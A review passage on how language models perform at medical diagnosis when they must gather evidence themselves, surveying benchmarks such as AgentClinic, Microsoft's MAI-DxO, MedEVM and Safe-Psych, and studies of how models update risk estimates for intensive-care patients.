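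As in Rao and colleagues' study, models score far lower under the strict rule than under the lenient one. Models without extra training on the hospital's records each matched the full set of recorded diagnoses in fewer than 4% of visits, and their best F1 was 0.40. A small model that Li and colleagues had trained on those records matched the full set in 32% to 36% of visits, about ten times as often, and had an F1 of 0.51. Its lead was much larger on exact matches than on F1, which suggests that the training mostly taught it how many diagnoses, and which ones, this hospital tends to record. When Li and colleagues compared models at a fixed number of guesses, the large untrained models were ahead with many guesses, and the trained model was competitive with only one.

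The most informative result for the start of a case comes from Li and colleagues, who separated the diagnoses a record supports into those that appear in it word for word, for instance in a radiology report, and those a reader has to infer from the findings. Only 43% appear word for word. The untrained models found 37% to 65% of these but only 3% to 31% of the ones they had to infer. These figures count only what the model found, so a long list can't lower them. Some of the missed inferred diagnoses could still reflect a mismatch with billing habits, since a model may leave out minor conditions.

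If models find a diagnosis much more easily when somebody has already written it down, then some of o1's success in the Boston experiment at admission, and perhaps even at triage, came from the notes of nurses and doctors. The physicians in that study could use the same notes, but a model working without a nurse or doctor would have no such notes.

To see how much the early evidence contributes, Li and colleagues removed everything from the record except the patient's demographic details and complaint. Their trained model's F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.34, but it still did about as well as some of the large models did with the full record.

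Li and colleagues also had a clinician diagnose 1,000 of the visits from the same information. On time-critical conditions, the ones an emergency doctor most wants to catch, no model matched the clinician's balance between catching true cases and avoiding false alarms. This is closer to the comparison Panthagani asked for than anything in the Boston experiment, though it included only one clinician.

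It also provides part of the analysis that Xing found missing. Every system did worse the older the patient was, including models never trained on these records. Sparser records probably do not explain this, because the share of diagnoses that the evidence supported varied by at most 5 percentage points between patient groups. Older patients tend to have several conditions at once, which may make it harder to tell which one brought them in.

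## Can models ask for the right information and know when they have enough?

In the Boston emergency experiment and in *EarlyDx*, nurses and doctors had already collected the information that the models read. A model that handles a case from the start must collect that information itself and decide when to stop. Tests that disclose information only on request measure both abilities.

### Exam questions turned into consultations

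*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) uses four models to act out each consultation. The model under test plays the doctor. A second plays the patient and is given only the history and symptoms. A third returns examination and test results when the doctor requests them, and a fourth compares the doctor's diagnosis with the reference answer. The doctor model has 20 exchanges with the patient or the test provider before it must give a diagnosis. The cases come from MedQA, MIMIC-IV hospital records and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4 sorted the facts of each case by which models may see them, and the researchers checked the result by hand.

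They compared eleven models, all long since superseded. These are some of the scores:

| Model playing the doctor | MedQA cases | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 58.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

For some models, accuracy on the MedQA cases fell to less than a tenth of their score on the original exam questions. Exam scores predicted consultation scores only weakly. The consultation also removes the answer options, so having to ask for information does not explain the whole drop. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, removing the options alone lowered the accuracy of twelve newer models by an average of 31 points.

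GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 52% to 25% when it was allowed 10 exchanges instead of 20, probably because it had not yet learned enough. With 30 exchanges, its accuracy was slightly lower than with 20, which Schmidgall and colleagues attributed to the longer text the model had to process. Three physicians who worked under the same rules averaged 54%, but with a margin of 28.5 points either way, so it is unclear from this comparison whether any of the better models outperformed doctors.

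Schmidgall and colleagues also instructed the doctor model to reason with a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to a recent case. Under such instructions, the open model Mixtral fell from 37% to 29%. In some consultations it fixed on the recent diagnosis and ignored symptoms that the patient mentioned later. GPT-4 lost less than 2 points and kept asking questions when new findings did not fit its first idea. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 resists premature closure, because the experiment partly measures whether a model obeys an instruction to reason badly. GPT-4 openly refused to follow the gender bias instruction in 25 of 215 consultations.

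### When a question is worth asking

A test is worth ordering only if at least one of its possible results would change what happens next. *DECIDE-Lab*, a mathematical framework for choosing laboratory tests, applies this to a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor can order two blood tests, procalcitonin and lactate. In this example, the doctor should order only procalcitonin, because whatever the result, lactate can no longer change the treatment. Starting with lactate is worse because the doctor would still need the procalcitonin result.

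The same reasoning applies to the invented woman with the swollen calf, who had a 60% probability of a pulmonary embolism. Suppose a blood test has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when positive and 0.3 when negative. Her odds would go from 1.5 to either 2.25 or 0.45, making her probability 69% or 31%. If the doctor would order a CT scan at either figure, the blood test adds expense and delay without changing the plan. The scan can lower her probability to 13%, which is low enough to reconsider the blood thinner. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative. The doctor has enough information once no remaining test could change the plan by enough to justify its cost, delay and risk.

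Benchmarks like *AgentClinic* limit how many requests a model can make but count every request equally, so a model isn't penalized for ordering an expensive scan when a cheap blood test would do. Microsoft researchers instead assigned a price to each medical test.

### Microsoft's gatekeeper and its bill

*Sequential diagnosis with language models* appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The main set of cases consists of 304 difficult patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a Russian report on the study, describes the procedure, which is the same for models and doctors:

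1. The model or doctor reads a short description of the patient.
2. It asks questions or orders tests, and receives the answers to those requests only.
3. Each test adds an estimated price to the bill for the case.
4. The model or doctor decides when to stop and gives a diagnosis.

The study's 2025 preprint explains how the second and third steps work. A model called the gatekeeper holds the complete case file and reveals a finding only when someone explicitly asks for it. If the request is for a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. This avoids a weakness of *Hx2Dx*, where a sensible but unrecorded test comes back as unavailable. It also keeps the replies from hinting at the diagnosis, since otherwise only tests that the original doctors had a reason to order would return results. The study prices each order by matching it to the billing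 codes that American hospitals use and looking up the charge.

The gatekeeper has access to the true diagnosis when it makes up test results. If those results fit the diagnosis too neatly, an unusual test could be more informative in the simulation than in a hospital.

### The simulated panel of doctors

On top of this test, Microsoft built MAI-DxO, a program that makes one model act as a panel of five doctors. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, describes their roles:

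- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it when new evidence arrives.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round, looking for those that would separate the diseases on the list.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and points out findings that do not fit it.
- A fourth doctor watches the cost, proposes cheaper tests that would be equally informative, and can veto an expensive one that would add little.
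- A fifth checks in the background that the reasoning is consistent and checks the names of the tests.

Because the same model plays all five roles, the panel has no more medical knowledge than the model does alone. But its routine forces the model to keep alternatives open and look for contradictions. The third role is meant to prevent premature closure. When the researchers reviewed some of the cases, they found that GPT-5 and o3 on their own were sometimes misled by an initial judgment and did not change direction in time.

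One of the paper's cases, as 字母榜 retells it, shows the intended effect. A patient with weak legs had been falling repeatedly for several months, and also bruised easily, had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on the falls and weakness, suspected a disease of the nerves or of the autonomic nervous system (which controls functions such as blood pressure), and ordered one test after another to investigate that. Its final explanation combined several factors and missed the cause.

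Starting from the same description, MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's gastric bypass surgery, which reduces how much the gut absorbs, and a diet with little fruit. Together these suggested scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C. The panel ordered a blood test for vitamin C, which confirmed the diagnosis.

GPT-5 had the medical knowledge needed in this case, since the panel that found the answer ran on the same kind of model. But its early hypothesis about the nerves determined which tests it ordered, and those tests could neither confirm scurvy nor suggest it. A mistaken first impression is therefore more damaging in on-request disclosure than in staged disclosure, where the tester would have supplied the vitamin C result regardless of the model's hypothesis.

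### Accuracy, cost and the doctors

The researchers chose the scurvy case as an example, and the panel's average benefit was much smaller than that case might suggest. According to Antipov, MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 cases correctly, compared with 78.9% for GPT-5 without the panel, a difference of about 13 cases. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, adds that Microsoft also tried the panel with models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

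Doctors did far worse on the same cases, getting 36.1% right when they could use reference works and the internet and 22.3% without any aids. On a second set of 325 patients admitted through emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the panel's own contribution was limited on the emergency cases. GPT-5 may have trained on published journal cases, but ordinary emergency patients are less likely to appear in its training text, so recognizing published cases probably does not explain most of the high emergency score.

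The costs give a less one-sided picture. With no limit on spending, MAI-DxO ordered more expensive workups than the doctors, at about $5,431 per case against $4,725. The researchers then made it economize:

| MAI-DxO setting | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| No spending limit | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| Tighter budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Tightest budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

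The tightest budget cuts spending by three quarters and lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, or about 11 of the 304 patients. Without a budget, the model spends $4,128 more per patient, or roughly $114,000 for each of those 11 correct diagnoses. That might be worth it for a treatable cancer but would not be for a harmless rash. The figures suggest that most of the evidence that decides a case is cheap, and that an unrestricted model keeps ordering tests well past the point where they usually change its answer.

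The comparison with doctors is less informative than its size suggests. The doctors were general practitioners, hospital generalists and emergency physicians, and each worked alone. In practice, cases this hard go to specialists or to a team, and the researchers tested neither. The patients existed only as text, so nobody had to examine a person, read an image or cope with vague answers. Every journal case involved a disease notable enough to publish. A general practitioner has to recognize the many patients who need no tests, and a system that does well on these cases could still order far too many for them. The study did not cover treatment.

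It does show that a strong model from 2025 can gather enough evidence to diagnose most difficult cases when it can ask freely. This seems to conflict with *Hx2Dx*, where lighter models from 2026 lost 25 to 37 points when they had to ask for information, and with the experiment described next, in which a model newer than GPT-5 did much worse. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules for requests. Microsoft's gatekeeper has an answer for every test, the panel can order three tests at once, and the model can choose when to stop.

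### Where the questioning goes wrong

A model that misses a diagnosis in an on-request test may have chosen the wrong thing to ask about, may have asked in a way that produced no answer, or may have received the decisive fact and misread it. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, separates these possibilities. The cases come from *AgentClinic*, a dermatology collection and a set of difficult diagnoses, 320 in all. Ten models worked in three conditions:

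- With full sight, the model reads the complete case.
- With foresight, the model requests evidence step by step without knowing what it will find.
- With hindsight, the model reads the complete case but not the reference diagnosis, picks the facts that matter most and puts them in order. A new session then diagnoses the patient from those facts alone.

Across the ten models, accuracy was high with full sight, dropped with foresight and regained most of the loss with hindsight. Ling then studied GPT-5.5 in detail on 181 cases, limiting the main analysis to cases the model could diagnose from the complete file. After each request, a separate session made a diagnosis from the evidence collected so far, so that a wrong earlier answer could not anchor it. Each request could return at most one fact.

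| Requests or selected facts | Foresight | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

One well-chosen fact helped the model more than twelve of its own requests, partly because many requests produced nothing new. Of the first six, only 58.7% produced a new fact, while 25.3% repeated something the model already had and 16.0% matched nothing in the file. Later requests also produced less. The first three brought an average of 2.09 new facts in total, and the next three brought 1.43. In a second group of 140 cases, the last six of twelve requests brought an average of 2.26 facts in total.

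To measure how much this waste mattered, Ling limited the hindsight selection to the number of facts that foresight had obtained. After three requests, hindsight's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.0%, still about 30 points above foresight's 33.1%. So roughly a quarter of the original gap came from having fewer facts, and the rest from having the wrong ones. In 64.6% of cases, the model had not obtained the single most useful fact within six requests.

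The wording of the requests was not the problem either. Ling gave the model a fixed menu of things it could ask about, with the results hidden, so it no longer had to phrase its own requests. On the 120 cases in this experiment, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% both with and without the menu, compared with 75.0% with hindsight. The model had trouble judging in advance which results would matter.

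GPT-5.5 was also poor at recovering from a failed request. After a repeated question, its next request brought something new 42.8% of the time, and after a request that matched nothing, 34.2%. What helped depended on the kind of failure:

| What had just happened | Next request on the same kind of evidence | Next request on a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| The answer repeated a known fact | 17.1% brought something new | 49.7% |
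| Nothing matched the request | 65.4% | 27.6% |

These are associations, but they make sense. If more blood tests would add no information, the doctor should move on to something else. If one blood test is missing from the record, a related one may well be there.

Ling treats hindsight as an upper reference, a standard no doctor could apply in practice. The model that selects the facts has seen every test result, so it can skip the nine normal ones and choose the abnormal biopsy. A good doctor on the first day would rightly order some tests that come back normal. The selected facts also come from a case the model can already solve, so they partly summarize its own conclusion. The 25-point gap between twelve requests and twelve chosen facts is therefore the most that better questions could gain, and no one could gain all of it. Scores from experienced doctors under the foresight rules would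 show how much is achievable, but the experiment includes none.

In *DynamicDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using videos of patients. They built 71 neurological consultations from published case reports, each with a clip of up to 30 seconds showing the patient's movements. The model watches the clip, asks all its questions about the history in one turn, orders all its tests in the next, and then gives a diagnosis. As with Microsoft's gatekeeper, every test on a common menu has a result, and the researchers filled in any that the report lacked. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B.

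Their most informative condition gave the models the tests that settled the case, along with the results, instead of letting them choose tests. Accuracy rose by 39 to 59 points, to between 73.2% and 93.0% depending on the model, so these models could generally interpret a decisive result once they had it. When they chose their own tests, they obtained only a small part of this decisive evidence (28.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, for example). However, providing the decisive tests is also a strong hint, because some of them, such as a genetic test, may come close to naming the disease.

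*DynamicDx* also shows that requests for tests mattered far more than questions about the patient's history. Li, Guo and colleagues reran the final step of each consultation after swapping out part of the information the model had gathered. Replacing its test results with those from a consultation without the video lowered the score by 12.1 points, while replacing the history lowered it by 0.3. The patients' records in this set answered few of the models' questions, so the history was less useful than it would be in a clinic.

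One reason the models chose tests poorly is that they often did not suspect the right disease. As in the scurvy case, it is hard to choose a test that would confirm a disease before thinking of it. Working from the video alone, the models left the true cause off their list in at least 84% of cases, and even when they described the movement correctly, they listed the cause only 18.9% of the time. A neurologist who saw only the clips did worse, listing the cause for 2 of 71, but also gave fewer possibilities per clip.

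### Answering too early or too late

The models in *OncoRounds* made fewer than two requests on average in the last round, when most of the new information was still available. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model decides that it has seen enough, without also having it choose what to ask. Its benchmark, MedEVM, contains 1,050 published case reports, each divided into single observations, 25.6 on average. Each case has ten possible diagnoses, the right one and nine plausible wrong ones. The model receives one observation per turn and either waits or picks a diagnosis, which ends the case.

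For every case there is a sufficiency boundary, the first turn at which the evidence rules out all nine alternatives. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, marked it independently, and Feng and colleagues kept only cases where all three agreed. Another model and five graduate students with medical backgrounds then checked the cases. Two kinds of timing error follow from this:

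- The model answers before the boundary, which is premature even if the answer is right.
- The model has reached the boundary and still waits.

Suppose the invented woman could have pneumonia, an embolism or any of eight other conditions, and the scan shows that she has pneumonia. A model that answers before the scan, on seeing the swollen calf, has answered too early, whether it says embolism or pneumonia. An ordinary accuracy score would still give full marks for pneumonia, even though the model was right by luck.

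Feng and colleagues tested nine open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. They ran seven of them a second time with the optional reasoning setting, or thinking mode, switched on:

| Model | Answered too early | Too early, with thinking | Correct answers | Correct, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
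| Qwen3.8 27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

The smallest model answered almost immediately and was right about as often as random guessing among ten options. Larger and newer models waited longer, but they often waited past the point where the evidence was sufficient, or never answered. The accuracy columns exclude cases a model never answered, so they overstate the performance of models that often gave no answer. Counting answers within one or two turns of that point as on time did not change the pattern.

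The effect of thinking is surprising because longer reasoning usually raises scores on medical questions. One possible explanation is that a model that reasons at length about three observations can build a persuasive argument for a diagnosis, while a model that replies immediately waits for the next observation. The experiment did not test this. It also included no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the result may not apply to the systems a hospital would buy. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model in thinking mode will be more careful about when to stop.

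Lack of knowledge explains little of the early answering. At the boundary, the models that had not yet answered gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. Feng and colleagues measured this in a copy of the conversation to avoid affecting the model's next move. The average leaves out cases in which the model had already answered, where it may have known less. In a second experiment, the researchers made the model wait until the boundary to answer in those cases, and accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points. Because only the timing of the answer changed, this is good evidence that stopping early caused many of the errors. A hospital could not use this remedy, since nobody there knows in advance where the boundary lies.

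The order of the evidence also affected the answers. Feng and colleagues shuffled only the observations before the boundary, so a model that reached the boundary had seen the same facts in either version. In 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model, the model gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one version. Early stopping probably accounts for much of this, since a model that commits at the fifth observation has read a different set of five after the shuffle. But outcomes also differed when the model reached the boundary in both versions, even though its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were then nearly the same. A small difference in probability seems to be enough to make a model answer instead of waiting.

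Models could also change course for bad reasons. In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues inserted a misleading observation that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in a weak or a strong form. The strong form lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one, and the added belief in the wrong diagnosis persisted after all the true evidence had arrived. Some of this is correct behaviour, since stronger evidence for another disease should shift a judgment, and a doctor would also be misled by a false finding presented as true. The clearer fault is that the model's next decision differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of cases depending on whether the researchers repeated an old observation or inserted irrelevant text, though neither contains anything new.

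MedEVM sets a stricter standard for having enough information than doctors do. A doctor who thinks pneumonia is 85% likely may reasonably start an antibiotic before ruling out an unlikely alternative, and can change the diagnosis later. In MedEVM an answer is final, and it counts as premature if even one alternative has not been ruled out. The rates of early answering therefore overstate how often a model would do something dangerous, though an accuracy of 11% to 38% in thinking mode would be dangerous under any standard.

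### Diagnose, ask or decline

Some patients' records never contain enough information for a diagnosis, so a model also needs to be able to report that it can't make one. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested this in psychiatry, where scans and blood tests usually can't settle a diagnosis. Its benchmark, Safe-Psych, uses 1,048 anonymized notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. The model receives up to five sections of each note in this order: symptoms on admission, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests, and other relevant conditions such as epilepsy.

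At each step the model writes a free-text reply, and GPT-5.4 classifies it as a diagnosis, a request for clarification or a refusal to diagnose. A diagnosis ends the case. After a request, the model receives the next section of the case regardless of what it asked for, so the test measures whether a model asks for information but not what it asks for. A request after the last section counts as a refusal. On a sample of 149 replies, GPT-5.4's classifications agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

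Two psychiatrists read each complete note, decided whether it supported a diagnosis, and marked the earliest section at which it did. A third settled disagreements. The psychiatrists did not rely on the hospital's diagnosis, because the doctors there had met the patient and knew things the anonymized notes leave out. The first two agreed on whether the information was sufficient in 90.4% of cases. They gave the same full diagnostic code in only 79.9% of the notes that both judged sufficient, which limits how well any model could score on diagnosis.

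The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with smaller open models and two trained for medicine. When Presacan and colleagues gave them complete notes and told them to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists had judged insufficient. Both psychiatrists found the information insufficient in 9% of the notes and disagreed about another 10%, so the 60% figure is based on about 90 to 200 people.

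When the notes arrived section by section and the prompt only asked for a diagnosis, the models seldom requested more information and often made a diagnosis before the psychiatrists thought there was enough evidence. A prompt that allowed them to ask for more information or decline to diagnose reduced these premature diagnoses, but it also made them decline in cases where the psychiatrists saw enough evidence. The models became less likely to diagnose in general, but not much better at recognizing when the evidence was sufficient. In a clinic, adding "ask if you are unsure" to the prompt can therefore prevent some wrong diagnoses while causing the model to miss others it should have made.

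The two psychiatrists also had hindsight, because they read the whole note before marking the section where the evidence became sufficient. Knowing that a patient turned out to be severely depressed may make the first section seem more convincing than it was. When the psychiatrists disagreed, Presacan and colleagues used the earlier section. Both choices tend to make the labelled point too early, so the benchmark is, if anything, lenient towards models that diagnose quickly.

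Premature diagnoses in Safe-Psych were less accurate than those made on time. Waiting for the next section might have corrected some of them. The lower accuracy alone doesn't show this, because models may rush the patients who are hard to diagnose, but Feng and colleagues' experiment with held-back answers makes it more likely.

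## Do models revise their judgment correctly when evidence changes?

In the experiments by Ling and by Feng and colleagues, models lost accuracy by asking for the wrong information or answering too soon. A model can also give the right evidence the wrong weight. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of a finding determines how much it should change a judgment. When a new result is clear, models usually revise their judgment in the right direction, but they tend to revise too much after a single striking fact and too little after the ordinary details of a conversation. They also shift towards any earlier estimate still in their context, even if it was poor.

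### Intensive-care patients, six hours apart

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied this with 2,000 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-IV database. Half went on to need invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube, between 12 and 72 hours after arrival. The other half did not, and Zeng and Zhang matched each of them to a ventilated patient by sex, age and type of unit. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, a model read a summary of the vital signs and laboratory results so far and estimated the probability that the patient would need ventilation within the next 24 hours. For the ventilated patients, the study used only time points before ventilation began.

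The model made every estimate after the first one twice. In one run it was given only the patient's data. In the other it was also given its previous assessment, including the probability and the evidence for and against, and had to state whether it was keeping or revising that assessment. The error is the difference between the estimate and what happened, so an estimate of 30% has an error of 30 points if the patient did not need ventilation and 70 points if they did. Zeng and Zhang repeated the experiment with a separate set of 2,000 patients and a different outcome, the start of continuous vasopressors (drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure).

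| Effect of seeing the previous assessment | Ventilation | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Later estimates compared | 4,580 | 4,444 |
| Error went up | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Error went down | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| Error unchanged | 23.5% | 24.5% |
| Average change in the estimate | +9.5 points | +10.0 points |
| Average change in the error | +3.6 points | +3.4 points |

These figures probably make the previous assessment look more harmful than it was. Half of the ventilation estimates concern patients who did not need ventilation, and some of the others were made more than 24 hours before it began, so the correct answer was usually "no". Any upward shift therefore increases the error more often than it reduces it, even when the shift is right. Suppose 30% of a group of patients will need ventilation, and a model correctly raises its estimate for each patient from 20% to 30%. The error grows from 20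 to 30 points for the 70% who turn out not to need ventilation, so Zeng and Zhang's method would count 70% of these improvements as harm.

The average error has the same weakness. Suppose the previous assessment raised every estimate by 9.5 points, and ventilation followed within 24 hours in 31% of the later cases. The average error would rise by 9.5 × (0.69 − 0.31) = 3.6 points, which matches the observed rise. The 31% is a guess chosen to make the numbers fit, but it is plausible for these patients.

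The Brier score, the average squared error, does not have this flaw, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. It rose only slightly with the previous assessment, from 0.281 to 0.284 (lower is better). The previous assessment therefore changed the estimates by an average of 14.9 points, up or down, but left them about as inaccurate as before.

The model's estimates were very inaccurate. Answering 50% for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the model's score in either run. Zeng and Zhang also report the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5, and the model scored 0.545 without its previous assessment and 0.541 with it. Matching the patients by age, sex and unit makes them harder to tell apart, but a model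 that can barely predict the outcome is a poor choice for studying good updating. A model that can predict ventilation might handle its earlier estimates quite differently.

The model in these runs was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. Zeng and Zhang repeated the ventilation experiment with seven others from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, including two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine. All eight had 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average error rose in every model, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The increase was smaller in the larger Qwen and Mistral models than in the smaller ones, but it was bigger in the larger MedGemma. The controlled experiments that follow used only Qwen3-8B, which had the largest increase, so their results may be close to the worst case even among small models. They are weak evidence about flagship models of late 2026.

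### New evidence, same earlier estimate

In real patients, the evidence and the model's earlier assessment change together, and nobody can tell which of them moved the next estimate. Zeng and Zhang therefore kept the patient's earlier condition and the model's earlier assessment fixed and invented the next set of measurements. In one version the patient's breathing got worse, and in a matching version it got better by the same amounts. The table shows how far the estimated risk of ventilation moved:

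| Strength of the change | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Extra oxygen | Risk if worse | Risk if better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 litre/min | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 litres/min | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 litres/min | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The model's estimate rose in at least 97% of cases where the patient got worse and fell in 87% to 92% of cases where the patient improved. Larger changes in the patient's condition nearly always moved the estimate further. When the new text only repeated old measurements, the estimate stayed the same 97% of the time, so the model was responding to the patient's condition, not just to the added text.

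The fault that Zeng and Zhang point to is the gap between the last two columns. A model that reacts more to bad news than to good news would be slow to lower its estimate when a patient recovers, which could keep someone in intensive care for longer than necessary. But some of the gap comes from the scale. A patient whose estimated risk is 20% can go up by 80 points and down by only 20. To allow for this, Zeng and Zhang divided each move by the room available in that direction:

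score for worsening = rise in risk / (100 − earlier risk)

score for improvement = fall in risk / earlier risk

From 20%, a rise of 40 points and a fall of 10 points both score 0.5, because each covers half of the possible change in that direction. After this correction, the deterioration score minus the improvement score was −0.03 for subtle changes, so the model reacted slightly more to improvement. The difference was 0.06 for moderate changes and 0.16 for strong ones. Zeng and Zhang conclude that the model does react more to deterioration when the change is large.

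The correction introduces its own bias, however. Suppose a patient's risk is 20% and a new finding has a likelihood ratio of 6. Bayes' rule raises the risk to 60%, which is half of the distance to 100%. An equally strong finding in the other direction, with a ratio of 1/6, lowers the risk to 4%, which is four fifths of the distance to 0%. A model that updated perfectly would therefore get a difference of −0.3. For equally strong findings, correct updating gives a negative difference when the earlier risk is below 50% and a positive one when it is above 50%. Zeng and Zhang split their cases into four groups by earlier risk and found a difference of +0.32 in the lowest group and +0.04 to +0.07 in the others. If the good and bad news were equally strong, the model's imbalance among low-risk patients was worse than the corrected figures suggest.

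The improvements and deteriorations probably were not equally strong. A patient with 97% oxygen saturation who breathes 18 times a minute cannot improve by 7 points and 14 breaths. Zeng and Zhang kept the invented values within physiological limits, which must have made many of the improvements smaller. Those limits matter most for patients who are already close to normal, who are also likely to have the lowest estimated risk. A doctor would change their estimate little on hearing that such a patient had become slightly more normal. The experiment shows that Qwen3-8B changed its risk estimates unevenly, but it can't show how much of the unevenness was a mistake, because nobody knows the true risk of a patient with invented measurements.

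### New earlier estimate, same evidence

In the reverse experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the estimate shown to the model as its own previous one. They set it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% without giving reasons. On average, the new estimate was 26.2 points higher when the supplied one was 90% than when it was 10%, and 24.5 points higher in the vasopressor experiment. Each 10-point increase in the supplied estimate raised the new one by about 3 points.

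They also report that average error was 0.262 higher when the supplied estimate was on the wrong side, such as 90% for a patient who did not need ventilation, than when it was on the right side. This is the same 26.2 points, because when the outcome is fixed, the difference between two estimates equals the difference between their errors. It is therefore not additional evidence of harm.

Giving an earlier estimate some weight can be reasonable, but the usual reasons do little to justify it here. An earlier estimate can contain information that the current record leaves out, as when Monday's doctor examined the patient and Wednesday's doctor has only the chart. In this case, the summaries covered the previous 24 hours and the last one came 24 hours after admission, so nearly all the data behind each earlier estimate were still in the context. Averaging two rough estimates can also cancel out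 some of their random errors, but predictions were no better in the run with the model's real earlier assessments. An ideal reader who knew that the supplied numbers were arbitrary would have ignored them, but the model did not know this because the prompt presented each number as its own previous assessment.

This is the clearest result in the study. It matters for hospitals because software that checks a patient every six hours may well pass each estimate to the next check. An early mistake would then bias every later estimate, even after the measurements that caused it had returned to normal.

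### Warnings and checks

Prompting Qwen3-8B to be careful with its earlier assessment reduced the pull of its old estimate but did not make it better at judging whether that estimate was right. An instruction to assess the current data by itself before looking at the earlier assessment reduced the pull by 1.4 points and left the average error practically unchanged. A warning that the earlier assessment might be wrong, outdated or overconfident reduced the pull by 1.3 points, but in an additional 4% of cases the error was now higher than in the run without any earlier assessment.

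Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule that works outside the model, which they call Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU):

1. The model estimates the risk with and without its previous assessment. The difference between the two is the revision that the previous assessment caused.
2. A program compares seven measurements, including oxygen saturation, breathing rate and blood acidity, with their values six hours earlier. Each counts as +1 if it has clearly worsened, −1 if it has clearly improved and 0 otherwise.
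3. If the total is at least 2 in either direction and agrees with the direction of the revision, the program keeps the revision. Otherwise it uses the estimate made without the previous assessment.

Suppose a patient's estimate is 30% from the current data alone and 40% when the previous assessment is included. If her saturation has dropped by 3 points and she needs another litre of oxygen, the total is +2 and the program keeps the 40%. If only her saturation has dropped, the program goes back to 30%.

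Without the rule, 60.4% of revisions made the estimate worse, compared with 46.9% of the revisions the rule kept. To check that this difference did not come merely from keeping fewer revisions, Zeng and Zhang randomly selected the same number of revisions 10,000 times, and on average 60.4% of those made the estimate worse. The rule does select better revisions, but it kept only 258 of 3,503 (7.4%), or 5.6% of all later estimates. About 137 of those improved the estimate and 121 made it worse. A stricter version, requiring a total of 3, lowered the share of harmful revisions to 41.6% but kept a revision in only 1.7% of estimates.

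The average error with the rule was no lower than when the model never saw its previous assessment. For this model and task, then, leaving out the old estimate and having the model reread the data was both the simplest remedy and the best available. That might fail for a patient whose history no longer fits in the context window. Zeng and Zhang describe the rule as a proof of concept.

### One new fact and a panel of experts

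Ventilation estimates can be checked against what happened to the patient, but there is no agreed answer to how much a single finding should change them. Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, get that answer from experts. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or plan, adds one fact, and asks whether that fact makes the diagnosis or plan more or less likely, usually on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. For the breathless 61-year-old, a question might propose pulmonary embolism and then add that her left calf is swollen.

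A panel of experts answers each question first, and an answer's score is usually the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten doctors answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0, then +1 earns full marks, +2 earns half and 0 earns a sixth. A score of 65% on such a test therefore does not mean that 65% of the answers were right.

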